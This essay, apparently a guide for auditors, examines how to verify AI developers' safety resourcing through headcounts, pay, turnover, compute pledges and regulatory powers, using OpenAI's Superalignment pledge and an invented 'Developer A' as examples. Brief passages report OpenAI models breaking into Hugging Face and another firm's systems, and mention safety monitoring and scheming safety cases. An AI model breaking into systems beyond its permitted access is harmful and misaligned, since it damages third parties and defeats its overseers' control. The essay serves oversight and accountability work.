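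Working without payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it still depended on the company for access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to hire evaluators that have no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking the most lenient. Until such a system exists, a board could hire the resourcing auditor itself on a fixed multi-year contract, so that the executives who set the safety budget can't end the arrangement.

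An auditor may see evidence but be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A resourcing audit should keep the same right and publish a similar table.

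McCandlish's argument is much weaker for resourcing data. A rival would learn very little from knowing that safety researchers wait three times as long for chips as product engineers do. A company could publish such ratios without the absolute quantities and still protect most of what it could reasonably call a trade secret.

Private access can also lead to open disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

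### What public evidence can show

A researcher without internal access has to rely on what companies publish or volunteer. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 survey included a well-designed question about safety staff, which told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave a figure for its safety staff. OpenAI listed two groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team, safeguards "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security.

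OpenAI's eight entries could represent 20 people or 400. Z.ai's "10+" referred to a single Safety Center, which the company described as working on immediate product safety. The institute's table shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question, although the company returned the survey. The table also seems to contain a layout error. In the row above, on whether each company released the same model it had tested, the text under OpenAI's name is about "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and repeats Google DeepMind's answer. Anyone who relies on these entries should check them with the institute or the companies.

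Longer technical documents have similar limits. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a published safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. They found substantial problems, but they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Public documents can show that a company has people capable of good safety work, but they rarely show whether anyone with power over a launch read that work.

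### What regulators can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers to obtain this evidence. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

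A staffing figure given to the AI Office therefore deserves more trust than the same figure in a press release. But it is still the company's own count, and the AI Office would need payroll or scheduler records to verify it. The Office must also link its questions to a duty under the Act. The EU Code of Practice helps with this because a developer that relies on the Code has agreed that its management will oversee safety resources.

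American law offers auditors less. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, but neither state requires staffing or compute figures. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that refused an auditor's request would face embarrassment at most.

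In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model, so testing a finished model misses them. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point is sound. It also applies to resourcing, since someone who works in the office for months will notice if the developer's own evaluators always get the model late.

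Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned access tiers would need the company's approval to publish.

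With a law, this access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. But it might still exclude the records that a resourcing audit needs most, because ordinary employees can't see their colleagues' pay or the finance department's accounts. Legislators who want embedded evaluators to check resourcing should explicitly name payroll, budgets and scheduler logs. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports the proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the labs have already fallen short of full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Mowshowitz also worries that companies could easily game mandatory risk reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate safety policy, so an auditor should find out which document the staff actually use.

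### Weighing whistleblower evidence

Employees may know about problems that no record shows, such as a director telling evaluators not to bother asking for more chips. Their evidence is strongest when it is first-hand, specific and easy to check. "We got the model on 12 June and dropped the expert trials" is much stronger evidence than "leadership doesn't care about safety", even if both are true. Two colleagues who heard the same story from the same manager count as one source.

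A grudge is a reason to check an account but not to dismiss it, since people on an understaffed team have good reason to be angry. Speaking out can also end a career, which makes people less likely to invent a story. The harder problem is that unhappy people are more likely to come forward. A whistleblower can establish that something happened, but the auditor needs logs or a random sample of interviews to find out how often.

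A lack of complaints from staff is weak evidence that a safety team has enough resources. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars the signer from criticising the company. Legal protection may not cover complaints about resources either. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An evaluator who reports only that the team is overworked may not qualify, but would have a much better case if they reported that the company had skipped tests promised in its published framework. Auditors should ask to see severance and confidentiality agreements before they treat a lack of complaints as reassuring.

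An auditor can best use a whistleblower's account by working out which record would confirm or refute it, then getting that record without exposing the source. If an evaluator says the company cut testing short on one model, the auditor should request the access logs for every launch that year, because requesting the logs for that launch alone would help the company find the source.

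## Counting safety staff and checking their seniority, pay and turnover

A headcount is only useful if two people applying the same rules to the same payroll get the same number. The auditor should write down the rules before seeing the company's list, then apply them to both safety and product staff.

### A counting procedure

The auditor should start by classifying people by what they do, because job titles are a poor guide. At some AI developers, a "member of technical staff" might train a model, attack it to find weaknesses or build its billing system. For borderline jobs, the auditor can ask whether the company would still need the work if its models could do no harm. It would still need engineers who reduce complaints about blocked requests, but not someone who tests whether the model can help make a pathogen.

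Some work, such as training a model to admit its mistakes, advances both safety and capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when Anthropic measured how it divided its research compute, it classed work as capability work if it advanced both equally. The same convention suits a staff count. It will miss some safety work, but a company will gain nothing by relabelling capability work as mixed. The auditor can publish a second figure that counts mixed work as safety work, to show readers how much the convention affects the result.

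The auditor then converts part-time work to FTEs, using project records to find out how people spent their time. The auditor excludes vacant posts, as well as people on loan to product launches for as long as the loan lasts. An evaluator who spends one month of a quarter on a launch counts as two-thirds of an FTE for that quarter. Contractors and fellows on temporary contracts should have their own line, because the company can let them go without announcing a cut. AI agents also do some safety work, but they belong in the compute accounts.

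The auditor should adjust for vacancies and part-time staff in both the safety and product teams. Removing only the safety function's empty posts would make it look smaller relative to the product teams than it is. A product engineer on loan to the safety function counts as safety staff for that period. Safety staff are probably lent to product launches most often just before a release, so the auditor should count staff then and at a quieter time.

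### Developer A's 240 safety staff

The list behind the invented Developer A's public claim contains five groups.

| Group | On the company's list | FTEs | FTEs in research and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Evaluation posts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Safeguards engineers | 70 | 70 | – |
| Moderation staff | 40 | 40 | – |
| People giving a quarter of their time | 40 | 10 | – |
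| Total | 240 | 210 | 90 |

Converting part-timers to full-time equivalents (FTEs) reduces the count from 240 to 210, or 10.5% of the company's 2,000 employees. The safeguards engineers and moderators do safety work, but most of it protects models the company already sells. Only 90 FTEs, or 4.5% of employees, are in research and evaluation.

The evaluation function has 30 posts, but 6 are vacant and 8 of the 24 evaluators are on loan to product launches. That leaves 16 people, or 0.8% of employees, to test the company's models for dangerous abilities.

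Removing the same 14 posts from the broad count lowers it only from 210 to 196, which is 9.8% of employees. Vacancies and loans therefore barely change the figure that Developer A would advertise, even though they cut its evaluation function almost in half. The auditor should report the broad count, the research and evaluation count, and the number of available evaluators, each with its definition.

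The comparison group also needs adjusting. If the 40 part-timers spend the rest of their time on product work, they add 30 FTEs to the 1,000 technical staff. Developer A then has 1,030 FTEs building models and products, or about 64 for each available evaluator, before the auditor removes any product vacancies.

### Public headcount estimates

Outsiders don't have payroll records, so they count the staff they can find in public sources. In March 2026, Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* estimated the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The full column, which appears in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts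 the total at 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees by the same estimate, so the safety share was about 3.4%.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. It also counted people with generic titles who might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and bug bounty participants, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they report. These choices raise the count, but a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online. Olson accepts that the result is a rough approximation.

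OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people reduce AI risks as their day job, and that it embeds safety across its key teams. That may well be true, and a company that knows who those people are could publish their number in FTEs. Safety staff would make up a tenth of the four companies' staff only if Glass.ai had missed about two out of every three of them. The estimates are probably good enough to show that safety staff are a small minority, but too rough to rank the companies.

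A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. An informal count of the whole AI safety field in 2025 found about 600 FTEs in technical safety work worldwide, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its compiler included only teams that worked full time on technical safety, estimated the size of some company teams from their published research, and acknowledged that the company figures might be too low. Anthropic's safety function may have grown between the two counts, but much of the gap between 40 and 119 must come from the different definitions of safety staff.

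The total number of employees can be just as uncertain. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market registration statement, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Days after that filing, press reports still put the workforce at "more than 2,500", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Glass.ai's 119 would be 4.8% of 2,500 people but 2.2% of 5,300. Neither percentage is right, because the 119 dates from March. An outsider needs both numbers for the same month, especially when a company is growing this fast.

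The filing gives outsiders a firm total headcount, which thezvi traces to page 228 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that a September draft did not disclose what the company spends on safety research. For the comparison group, a separate company report shows that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If 56% still held in September, Anthropic had roughly 3,000 technical staff. Securities regulators could make such estimates unnecessary by asking listed developers to report safety staff as a separate category.

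### What job postings can show

Job postings are public and easy to count, and they may show where a company is investing. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, by Denain and Hutcheson (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses open roles at the leading developers. Over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and the analysis doesn't give a share for safety.

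The percentages represent fairly small numbers of postings. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of its listed roles, which implies about 700 roles, including roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. A team with many openings could be growing quickly or failing to replace people who leave.

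Job postings are more useful to an auditor when tracked over time. An outsider who saves a company's careers page every week can see how long each safety role stays open and whether the company withdraws it. If evaluation jobs stay up for eight months and similar engineering jobs for two, the auditor can ask the hiring manager why. The reason might be that very few people can test a model's knowledge of virology, or that the salary was too low.

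### Reports on xAI

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has the lowest reported safety headcount of any leading developer. A letter described on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, cites Washington Post reporting that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January. A former employee claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that an engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok.

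These accounts agree with the Future of Life Institute's failure to find a meaningful safety team at xAI, but together they are weaker evidence than they appear. The figure of "two or three" comes with no definition of safety work. The former employee is anonymous, and the lawsuit concerns how xAI treated one engineer, so it can't show how many safety staff the company had. All of the accounts may also reflect the views of the same small group of colleagues. xAI could easily disprove the claim by listing its safety staff and their jobs, but it didn't reply when Olson asked.

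### Seniority and pay

Headcount is a poor guide to what a research team can achieve. Olson notes that most of the protein-folding work behind Demis Hassabis's Nobel Prize was done by a core team of roughly a dozen people at a company of about 4,000. A small safety team might do equally well, but only if it has very good people and the means to keep them.

To test seniority, the auditor compares the share of staff at each grade in the safety function and the comparison group. The benchmark has to be recent because AI is changing whom companies hire. Financial Express reports that junior employees fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical departments in early 2025 to 14%. A safety team that matched the early 2025 figure would now be less experienced than its peers.

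The auditor should also check the grades of people on loan, because a product team facing a deadline will ask for the best evaluators it can get. If the 8 evaluators missing from Developer A's team include its only specialists in biology and cybersecurity, the remaining 16 can do less than two-thirds of the full team's work.

Pay comparisons have to include stock as well as salary. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in one recent quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock-based compensation, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Two engineers with the same salary could have very different total pay. Advertised salary ranges are too wide to help much, since base pay for staff software engineers at Anthropic runs from $350,000 to $850,000.

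The date of an equity grant can matter more than its size. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.89, and in April 2026 the company bought shares back at $25.91. At that buyback price, 10,000 options with the average exercise price were worth about $230,000, while someone who joined later with a higher exercise price would have gained less from the same number. An auditor who ignored joining dates could conclude that the company underpaid its safety team when the team was just newer. A fair comparison is between people of the same grade who joined in the same quarter, using the value of each grant on the day they received it.

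Since evaluators shouldn't have launch bonuses, the auditor should check whether the company makes up the difference. If it doesn't, moving from product to evaluation means a pay cut, and the evaluation team will find it harder to recruit good engineers.

### Promotions and vacancies

Promotion rules can disadvantage safety staff even if nobody intends it. A product engineer can point to a feature that a million people use, while an evaluator's best work may be a report that led the company to delay a launch, which could annoy the promotion panel. The auditor should read the written criteria, find out who sits on the panel, and compare promotion rates at each grade over several years. One year is too short for a small team, because a single promotion among 16 evaluators changes the rate by about 6 percentage points.

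Vacancies are easier to interpret. A fifth of Developer A's evaluation posts are empty. The same vacancy rate across the 1,000 posts in model development and product would leave the company 200 people short, and its executives would probably treat that as an emergency.

The auditor should measure how many days pass between the approval of a post and the new person's first day, for both safety and product teams. If Developer A's 6 evaluation posts stay empty for nine months, it loses four and a half person-years of testing that its budget appears to pay for. The auditor should also find out which stage of hiring causes the delay. Few applicants would suggest a shortage of specialists, but if the finance department takes five months to sign an offer, the company is choosing to hire slowly.

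### Why turnover alone is ambiguous

The best-known departures of safety staff were from OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

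Losing nearly half of a specialist group within months is serious, and Leike's account is public and first-hand. But the count comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Nobody has published the departure rate for OpenAI's product engineers over the same months, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss was specific to safety. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

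Some people who leave a developer move to a rival. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike left OpenAI to do basically the same job at Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, later joined Anthropic too. An audit of OpenAI should count both as losses, even though the field lost neither. Where people go is also evidence of why they left. Someone who leaves for the same work at a rival was probably unhappy with the employer, whereas someone who leaves the field may have been tired of the work.

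Safety staff departures can be part of wider turnover at a company. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026. Fortune (2026) counted another cofounder and at least six other researchers who left within the same few weeks. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company, some of them through layoffs and firings. Ba's exit matters for resourcing whatever the reason, because it left xAI without its head of safety, but with so many others leaving, it is weak evidence that xAI treated safety staff worse than other staff.

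Owning shares can encourage staff to leave or to stay. Anthropic's chief executive has reportedly worried that wealth from the stock-market listing could make it harder to keep staff who care about the company's mission. The filing lets certain eligible holders transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the 2026 annual results, so departures may cluster around those dates. Unvested shares encourage people to stay, because they forfeit them by leaving. An unhappy evaluator may stay two more years to collect them, so low turnover doesn't prove that a team is content.

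Turnover in a small team also varies by chance from year to year. Suppose that all 6 of Developer A's vacant posts belonged to evaluators who left in the past year, a turnover of 20%, while 15% of product staff left. If each of the 30 evaluators independently had the same 15% chance of leaving as product staff, the team would still lose 6 or more people in about 29% of years. An auditor should give the difference little weight without several years of data.

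Leaders' departures are often the most informative, because there are few enough to investigate one by one. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, wrote on resigning of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. This statement is too vague to establish that the team lacked resources, but an auditor could ask Sharma which requests the company refused, then look for them in the budget drafts.

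### Whether teams survive reorganisations

Companies often close a team and say that its work continues elsewhere, as OpenAI has done repeatedly. In February 2026 it closed its seven-person Mission Alignment team, created in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up" and took the new title of chief futurist. That would be a reasonable explanation for closing a temporary project, but a mission to benefit humanity has no obvious end date. Achiam has since left the company, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

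In July OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also left. The company put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, and named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The change might give safety staff more influence over how the company trains its models, but the same executive now divides staff between research and safety, which is a conflict of interest.

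The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that senior staff in different groups now handle different risks. Much of the dispute is about whether that arrangement still counts as a team, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The practical danger is that no group now looks at all the risks together, so a model with moderate abilities in both biology and hacking might not concern any of them.

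An auditor can largely ignore the team's name and track its people and their work. The auditor lists everyone who was on the team the day before the reorganisation, with their tasks and FTEs, then checks the same people and tasks three months and a year later. Suppose a team of 20 full-time staff is split among four product groups. A year later all 20 still work for the company, but they spend an average of two days a week on their old tasks, and nobody else has taken over the rest. The company can truthfully say that it cut no jobs, even though safety work has fallen from 20 FTEs to 8.

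## Tracing money and computing power from promise to use

A safety team can keep all its people through a reorganisation and still get much less done if it loses the chips its researchers need to run experiments. Compute goes through five stages. Executives promise it, the finance department budgets for it, and infrastructure managers allocate it to a team. Some of that allocation is usable, and the team uses some or all of the usable part. Money follows a similar path. An auditor who looks at only one stage could misjudge how well the company funds safety.

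A promise can be so vague that nobody can break it. "A tenth of our compute" could mean a tenth of research compute or a tenth of all compute, for one year or for ten. The budget can then fall short of the promise or overstate how much compute it provides. If the finance department charges the safety team customer prices for compute, and those are twice the company's own cost, a $100 million budget buys compute that costs the company $50 million.

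Allocations can arrive late. A team whose chips are due in January but come in March loses a sixth of its computing time for the year. The chips may also be old, or other teams' jobs may keep interrupting the work. Low use doesn't prove that a team had more than it needed, because the team may have had too few engineers to use it all, or may have heard only on Friday afternoon that it could have 5,000 chips for the weekend.

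### Developer A's promise of 10%

Developer A, a hypothetical company, used 1 billion chip-hours last year, 600 million of them for research. It had promised its safety function 10% of research compute.

| Stage | Million chip-hours | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 60 | 10% |
| Allocated | 36 | 6% |
| Used before other jobs took priority | 24 | 4% |
| Same work in full-speed chip-hours | 18 | 3% |

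The last row adjusts for older hardware. Half of the 24 million chip-hours ran on older chips that work at half the speed of the newer ones, so those 12 million hours are equivalent to 6 million on newer chips. Adding the 12 million hours that ran on newer chips gives 18 million newer-chip hours.

Each loss has a different cause. Budget papers should show whether the finance department never funded the first 24 million missing chip-hours or infrastructure managers gave them to someone else. The scheduler logs record the 12 million that went to higher-priority jobs, and the hardware inventory shows why the last 6 million were lost. Developer A could truthfully announce that it allocated 36 million chip-hours to safety, although its safety teams got only half that much work out of them.

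Even 18 million may be too high, because an interrupted job loses any work done since it last saved its progress. If a job on 1,000 chips saves every four hours, an interruption at a random moment loses two hours of work on average, or 2,000 chip-hours.

### Denominators and old chips

The same 18 million chip-hours are 3% of Developer A's research compute but 1.8% of all its compute. Research compute is usually the better denominator for a research team because it excludes the chips that serve customers. But the company can shrink that denominator by relabelling research as product work. If Developer A relabelled 200 million chip-hours this way, the safety share would rise from 3% to 4.5%. The auditor should therefore report safety's share of both research compute and all compute.

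*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify that a developer has slowed down, and includes a hypothetical disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 21% to serving customers, while 7% sits idle. From these figures, a developer could advertise a safety share of 4% (other research as a share of all compute), 6% (other research as a share of research compute), or 8% (other research plus classifiers as a share of all compute). All three may be too high, since "other research" can include work on product features that don't make models more capable.

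The auditor also needs to convert chip-hours to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's theoretical speed in 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, an hour on Nvidia's newer GB200 is worth about 2.5 hours on an H100, and an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 is worth about 0.66. A company that gave its safety team H100s and its product team the same number of GB200s would report equal chip-hours, even though the product team had about 2.5 times as much theoretical computing power. Real jobs rarely reach theoretical speeds, so the auditor could ask engineers to time one typical safety experiment on each kind of chip.

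The auditor has to convert both the safety chip-hours and the research total to full-speed units. The 3% for Developer A is correct only if its 600 million research chip-hours are already in those units. If 100 million of them had run on half-speed chips, the total would fall to 550 million and the safety share would be 3.3%.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of OpenAI's promise. In the first, right after announcing the team, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, it adds "over the next four years", dedicates the compute to solving superintelligence alignment, and expects many teams to contribute.

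OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members left. Days later, Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. It had depended on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn.

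Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

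In a letter on Senator Schatz's website, five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could reply without giving one. An auditor should ask for the percentage whether or not the developer says it will keep its pledge.

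The most specific figures come from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", so the promise was useful to OpenAI even if it went unfulfilled.

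The four people may include some of Kahn's sources, so the two investigations can't be counted as having ten independent sources between them. But they agree on the main point, and Leike has stated part of it on the record. If the figures were badly wrong, OpenAI could refute them with its own compute records.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

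The readings differ widely because OpenAI was growing fast. If its total compute were C in the first year and tripled every year, the four-year total would be C + 3C + 9C + 27C, or 40C.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 8C | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2C every year | 0.8C | 2% | 20% |
| 0.2C in all, spread evenly | 0.2C | 0.5% | 5% |

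The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, though it is probably the one most people took from the headline. Bloomberg's report on the letter to the senators left out those words and described a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed that its data centres used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so compute grew faster than power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute would shrink even faster as a share of the total.

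The team lasted less than a year, so the last column is the fairest test of how OpenAI treated it. If the compute was due in equal yearly amounts, even the least demanding reading of the pledge required 5% in the first year, and the team reportedly got 1–2%. OpenAI could still have been keeping the pledge if it planned to deliver most of the compute near the end, or if other teams were doing enough work on superintelligence alignment to make up the difference. Ordinary product safety shouldn't count towards the pledge, because the 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make ChatGPT and similar models safer. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still argue that it has time to meet the pledge.

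Compute that reaches safety teams late would do less to reduce risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. These results come from a simplified model and are not forecasts, but it makes sense that safety research helps more if it comes before dangerous models.

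Managers were refusing the team's requests for compute when it had far less than a fifth of OpenAI's total, though a few dozen people perhaps couldn't have used the full fifth. According to Kahn, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

An auditor can check a promise only if it specifies an amount, a date, a recipient and a type of chip. Developer A could promise its alignment and evaluation teams at least 15 million H100-equivalent hours every quarter, at a priority that only the chief executive can lower, and only by giving a written reason each time. The yearly total would still be 60 million hours, but everyone would know by April whether the company was keeping its promise.

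### Who can take compute back

If an executive can withdraw a team's chips every quarter, the team can count on them for only three months at a time. Quarterly reviews are useful because research plans change and chips are too expensive to leave with a failed project. But a nine-month safety experiment has to pass at least two reviews, and researchers who expect to lose their chips will choose shorter experiments. The auditor should compare how much each safety and product team's allocation changed from one quarter to the next.

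Day to day, the scheduler's priority settings determine whose job runs. The auditor should find out who sets them and whether a safety job can ever interrupt a product job. In August 2026, OpenAI was moving its research into more secure computing environments after its models broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. This is a good sign, and an auditor could use logs of how long each team waited to measure how much difference the policy made.

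Some safety teams get computing power because an influential person argues for them. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to win its case for compute, and he never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman. A written rule protects a team's allocation better than one person's influence. To see whether Developer A has such a rule, the auditor could ask what would happen to the safety function's allocation if its head resigned, then check what happened the last time a head of safety left.

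An AI developer's executives can't reallocate every chip that runs its models. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that the developers may have no operational control over chips that run their models inside a cloud company's own products. Whether these chips are counted could change estimates of the developers' compute by around 10–25%. An auditor measuring how much compute executives could have given to safety should exclude these chips.

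### Refused requests

Last year Developer A refused 9 of its safety function's 15 requests for extra compute (60%) and 12 of its product teams' 60 requests (20%). Asking the Justice Department's question about refused resources should reveal this kind of gap.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the company had picked the 21 requests to refuse at random from all 75, 9 or more of them would have been safety requests only about 0.4% of the time. But the two groups may have asked for different amounts of computing power. Suppose that 12 of the safety requests and 16 of the product requests were for more than a million chip-hours, and that the company refused three-quarters of these large requests from each group and none of the small ones. It would then have refused 9 safety requests and 12 product requests, the observed numbers, while treating both groups the same way.

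The auditor should therefore compare requests of similar size, made at similar times and with similar notice. The requests should also be of similar quality, since a vague two-line request should be refused whichever team sends it. If the gap disappears after these adjustments, the auditor should still ask why so many safety requests were large. Product teams might already have their big training runs in the annual budget, while safety researchers have to request each one separately. In that case, the refusals result from an unfair budget.

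The totals also leave out requests that researchers were too discouraged to make. To find signs of this, the auditor can look for experiments that staff planned and then shrank or dropped without requesting chips.

### Costs that safety and product share

OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the compute that the monitored models need, is hard to classify because it serves both public safety and the company's own research. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring, which makes it look like pure safety spending. But a company whose models have already broken into another firm's systems needs monitoring just to keep doing research, and the same monitoring protects OpenAI's own computers, its customers and the public.

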